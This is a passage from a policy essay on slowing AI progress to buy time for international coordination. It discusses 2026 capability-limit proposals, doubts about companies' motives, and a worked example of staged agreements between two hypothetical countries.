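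OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, instead calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Diario TI notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also hasn't said who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

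Some people doubt the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the September call was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". Anthropic made its November announcement 11 days after listing its shares. A leading company could benefit from rules that held back its competitors. But a delay can be useful whatever the motive, provided the company stops and its rivals don't overtake it.

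A slowdown gives parliaments more time to vote and engineers more time to build sensors, but it delays coordination tools that depend on better AI. If mediation were two doublings behind the dangerous ability, slowing progress from one month per doubling to seven would stretch the gap from 2 months to 14. This is a good reason to exempt coordination tools from a slowdown where possible, although that is difficult because the abilities they need overlap with the dangerous ones.

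### Does a slowdown need the coordination it is meant to buy?

A lasting slowdown is difficult because it itself requires an agreement between rivals. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that can't check on its rivals has a reason to keep its pauses short. Governments have the same problem, and a delay by two American companies doesn't bind anyone in China.

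The reply is that a small agreement can come first and buy time for a larger one. Suppose progress doubles every four months, mediation leads by two doublings and adoption takes 12 months, so Norvia and Palen are on course to be four months late:

1. After two months, they agree on a simple measure that existing tools can check, and it stretches each doubling to six months. Half a doubling has already gone.
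2. Six months later, with better equipment and some experience of working together, they sign a stronger agreement that stretches each doubling to 12 months. Half a doubling is left, and it now lasts six months.
3. The danger arrives after 14 months instead of 8, and the mediator has been in use for two months.

Without the first agreement, the whole lead would have run out in the month when they signed the second.

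The early steps may not need a treaty. One government can require its own companies to wait between models, as Amodei proposes, and to let independent experts in to check. The AI company employees who wrote to the American government in July also wanted it to prepare for international pacing. Simple network taps might take only months to build, so a first agreement could use them.

But each step has to gain more time than it takes to negotiate. In the example, if the first agreement took eight months, it would come too late to save any of the lead. It would also fail if a third country kept going at full speed. A weak first agreement might make a stronger one less likely if politicians treated it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.
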